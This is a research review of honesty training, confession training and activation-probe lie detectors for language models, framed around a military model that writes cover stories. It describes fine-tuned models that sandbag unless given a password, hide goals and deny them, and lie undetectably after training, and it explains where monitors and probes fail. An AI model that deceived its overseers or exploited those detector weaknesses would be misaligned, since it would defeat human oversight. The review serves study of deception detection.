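Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested whether general training in honesty carries over to situations it did not cover. They used five settings in which Anthropic's Claude models lie. In two, the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied because of its prompt, either by playing a role from MASK or by giving wrong answers to a user who seemed to intend harm. The other three used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. One underperformed in mathematics unless its input contained a password, one followed instructions written in cipher and denied doing so, and one denied having a hidden goal.

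The researchers excluded training examples that required knowledge of these settings, because an overseer who could already recognise the lies would hardly need the method. Like an overseer who can't read the cipher, a staff officer without clearance for a deception plan may be unable to recognise the lies. The best method was to fine-tune the model to answer honestly when a user's prompt encouraged deception. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The starting rate was low partly because the researchers had selected questions on which the models lied, so these figures don't represent ordinary use. The gain is large for training on unrelated material, though the models still lied in about a third of cases.

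A military developer would have trouble using this method on the deception model. A planner's order for a false press notice is a prompt that encourages deception, so training the model to answer such prompts honestly would interfere with its job. Wang and colleagues suggest that if honesty training makes a model less useful, developers can train a copy to be honest and use it to audit the working model, which they leave unchanged.

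Researchers tested detection by asking models to judge whether statements were lies. They scored the judgments by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The original model scored 0.82 when asked to judge its own statements, and the honesty-trained copy scored 0.88. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the training data on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The honesty-trained model averaged 0.864, or 0.884 with honesty prompting, and a separately trained observer did very slightly better.

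Other results on honesty training are smaller or harder to interpret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, a form of concealment the researchers had not installed. General honesty training helped an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model recognise its own untruthful answers, but did not help a 32-billion-parameter one. In the customer-service study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, honesty training lowered a Qwen model's deception rate from 21% to 17–18%, with wide margins of error.

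*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a lie detector providing the training signal, raised its honesty on MASK while its general abilities stayed close to the original's. Across all the training variants, models wrongly refused at most 6% of harmless requests. But part of any gain on MASK might come from a model refusing to write disinformation on request, and a deception planner needs a model that will write it.

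### Training models to confess

Another approach is to let the model do its work and then make sure it tells the truth about what it did. This suits the military case better, because the planner wants the false notice and only needs honest answers about it.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit its mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and turned each into two short conversations. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says it was. In the other, the model gives a wrong answer and admits it when asked. The training therefore taught the model to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

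The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden goal in the system prompt and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip for a user while also arranging to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted that it did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without one. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

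This is the widest generalization in any of the honesty research described here, because admitting a wrong answer in a school quiz is very different from confessing a secret goal after a hundred steps of work. The hidden goal also resembles a cover plan, since the model holds a secret, has orders to protect it and misleads its user in the meantime.

Two further experiments help explain why it worked. Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions. The model had to learn to produce the false answers itself. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. The researchers mostly destroyed the effect when they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to admit errors according to the answer key. Training it to answer according to its own mistaken belief restored much of the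 effect.

A developer could train a deception model to be honest with its operators using the falsehoods it routinely produces. After each cover story in the training data, the planner would ask which statements are false, and the example would have the model list them correctly. This idea is an inference from an experiment on quiz answers, and nobody appears to have tried it with texts meant for a third party.

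The method also has drawbacks that matter more to an armed force than to most users. When the model's standing instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience probably contributed to the confessions without being the main cause. A deception model would also have to confess only to people entitled to know, which brings back the problem of telling operators from targets.

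The training also left the misconduct itself unchanged, and the model completed its hidden goals about as often as before. All of those goals came from the prompt. A habit acquired through fine-tuning may be harder to confess, since the model may be unable to describe it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies directly to spillover.

They also interrogated a confession-trained copy about work that the original GPT-4.1 had done. The copy did somewhat worse than a model questioned about its own work, especially at recovering details, but far better than the original. This result supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion of keeping a separate honest copy as an auditor.

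### Detectors that read the model's activity

Unlike questioning, probes don't depend on the model's cooperation. A developer records the model's activations on examples of honest and dishonest answers and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores new answers and flags those above a threshold.

Some recent results on detection are good. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for falsehood flagged more of the suspicious steps in agents' work than a separate monitoring model did when both were set to raise false alarms 1% of the time. The best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more on Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, but the probes did far worse on the smallest models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern, with accuracy no better than chance on a model of 1.5 billion parameters and above 90% on larger models trained to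 reason. Such probes may therefore be of little use to a unit that runs a very small model on an offline laptop.

These tests mostly use lies that researchers prompted. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared such lies with ones that come from training. The team fine-tuned 13 models based on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 to hide something and deny it when asked. One model believed that its user was a woman. It translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French with feminine endings and explained why in its written reasoning, but when the user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The team kept only the answers whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which is good evidence that the model was lying and not merely repeating a trained phrase.

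The table gives the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

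A fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the published code for the first probe in the table. After they corrected the error, the share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from the reported 96% or more to 73.2%.

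The "did you lie?" probe gives the clearest sign that training itself makes lies harder to detect. It scored 0.85 when a prompt made the model hide the user's gender, but did much worse when fine-tuning produced the same behaviour. If this also holds for deception training, a developer could not rely on a detector just because it caught prompted lies.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) seems to point the other way. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, honest and dishonest states became easier to separate in five models, with AUROC rising by 0.162 to 0.275. But the researchers warn that the probes may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning instead of a stronger internal sign of honesty. Cooney and colleagues' test is harder because their models had to state a falsehood while holding the true belief.

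### Different lies need different detectors

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single detector for every kind of lie, which a military buyer would want, is unlikely to work well. They trained probes for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluff, forgery and lying under pressure, and tested them on ten sets of honest and dishonest answers, using Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

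The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe that could be chosen in advance reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set afterwards gave 0.797, but no one could do this in practice without knowing the type of lie. On the MASK questions about well-known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on lies told under pressure raised the score to 0.697.

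Matching the probe to the type of lie also worked when the researchers knew the type beforehand, though less reliably. On new test data, the matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the best three for only eight.

In Anthropic's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play, the setting closest to writing a cover story in somebody else's voice.

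Looking inside the model for a ready-made sign of deception has not worked well either. DeLeeuw and colleagues examined features that automatic labelling had connected with deception. Most stayed inactive while models lied in a game, and adjusting them did not stop the lying, although the samples were small. *Rift* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a common signature, reporting that a probe built on one model family detected deception in others and across languages. The probe also carried over from role-played lies to a bluffing game, but the model was instructed to lie in both. The result supports a shared signature for lies told on instruction, which an influence staff already knows about.

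### Ordered falsehoods and false alarms

A deception model writes many false statements on orders, and its operators need to find the few that nobody ordered. Existing detectors seem to be best at finding the ordered ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) divided deceptive answers by whether an added instruction had prompted them. The detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed deception from truthful answers, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on deception without an instruction. The two lowest scores were barely better than guessing.

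This happens partly because developers often train probes by showing the model the same true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The probe can learn only from the difference between the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of these instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. A planner might see the same false alarm after asking for the convoy's real position in the conversation that contains the order for the cover story.

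von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes could tell true answers from false ones when each came with its own prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt gave nothing away. For Llama 3.3, the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A minimal probe like the one that caught sleeper agents had scored only 0.549 in the easier version, and it fell to 0.325.

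In another of their tests, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so following the instruction means giving the wrong answer. Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below 0.5 because they rated obedience as honesty. The one exception was unreliable on the other tests. If the same happened in a headquarters, a probe would rate a model as honest for following orders to give the supply sergeant the cover story, and as dishonest for telling him the truth against orders.

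Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding examples in which the model is instructed to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the characters' answers and a perfect 1.000 on the tests of obedience and two other confusions. This is an advance, although they had designed the training data with those confusions in mind. They count an answer as a lie whenever it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even if the model is playing a part. That definition makes sense for protecting the public, but it makes every good cover story a lie, so the improved probe would presumably flag them all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* had already described a hypothetical signal that marks statements as true or false whoever produced them, and called it a useful input for a lie detector. Such a signal still doesn't show who is meant to believe the statement.

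*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an excellent AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe. When the probe was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of falsifications. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%.

The example below borrows these rates and applies them to single texts. The other numbers are invented. In a month, a model writes 10,000 texts. Of these, 2,000 are ordered falsehoods for targets and 8,000 are answers to staff, and 80 of the answers to staff are lies. Let *s* be the share of falsehoods that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate on honest text. The number of alarms is

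A = *s* × (2,000 + 80) + *f* × 7,920.

| | *f* = 2%, *s* = 56.8% | *f* = 1%, *s* = 18.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on ordered falsehoods | 1,136 | 378 |
| Alarms on honest answers to staff | 158 | 79 |
| Alarms on lies to staff | 45 | 15 |
| Lies to staff missed | 35 | 65 |
| Share of all alarms that are lies to staff | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| The same share if the detector reads only answers to staff | 22% | 16% |

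At the 2% setting, the staff would get about 1,340 alarms a month, of which 45 would matter. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 220 hours, and the staff would probably start ignoring the detector well before that. The stricter setting would cut the alarms by about two-thirds, but it would miss most of the lies, and the proportion of useful alarms would not improve.

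Running the detector only on answers to staff helps far more than adjusting the threshold, because it removes every alarm on falsehoods the model was ordered to write. The staff would have about 204 alarms to check, or 34 hours' work, and more than one in five would be a real lie. Limiting the detector this way is easy when planners use a separate system to write their cover stories.

Lies to operators are harder to detect when the same conversation also contains ordered deception. Suppose that 1,000 of 7,900 honest answers come after an order to deceive, and that this raises the false-alarm rate on them from 2% to 20%. False alarms would then rise from 158 to about 338, and only 12% of all alarms would point to real lies. Cases where the model is ordered to deceive its own side's users would also remain a problem, because a detector's output wouldn't show whether a commander had authorised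 the answer that a supply sergeant received.

All these figures assume that the detector catches unordered lies as well as it catches ordered ones. The lowest scores in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* suggest that it could be no better than chance on unordered lies. It would then flag lies and honest answers at the same 2% rate, and the staff would check 160 answers to find one or two of the 80 lies.

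A detector made for this job might do much better. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from the same sets they used for testing, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A developer could try the same with pairs of texts that differ only in who is deceived. In one text, the model writes a false notice for the enemy and answers its planner truthfully, and in the other it misleads the planner too. Nobody appears to have built such a detector.

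The developer would need many examples of a model lying to its own planner, and good reason to believe that each was a lie. Hopkins and colleagues found this difficult even with simpler material. About a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, and the role-play cases remained doubtful because a model playing a company's press officer may not treat the company's story as false. The same doubt would apply to many answers from a model that regularly writes in the voice of a cover story.
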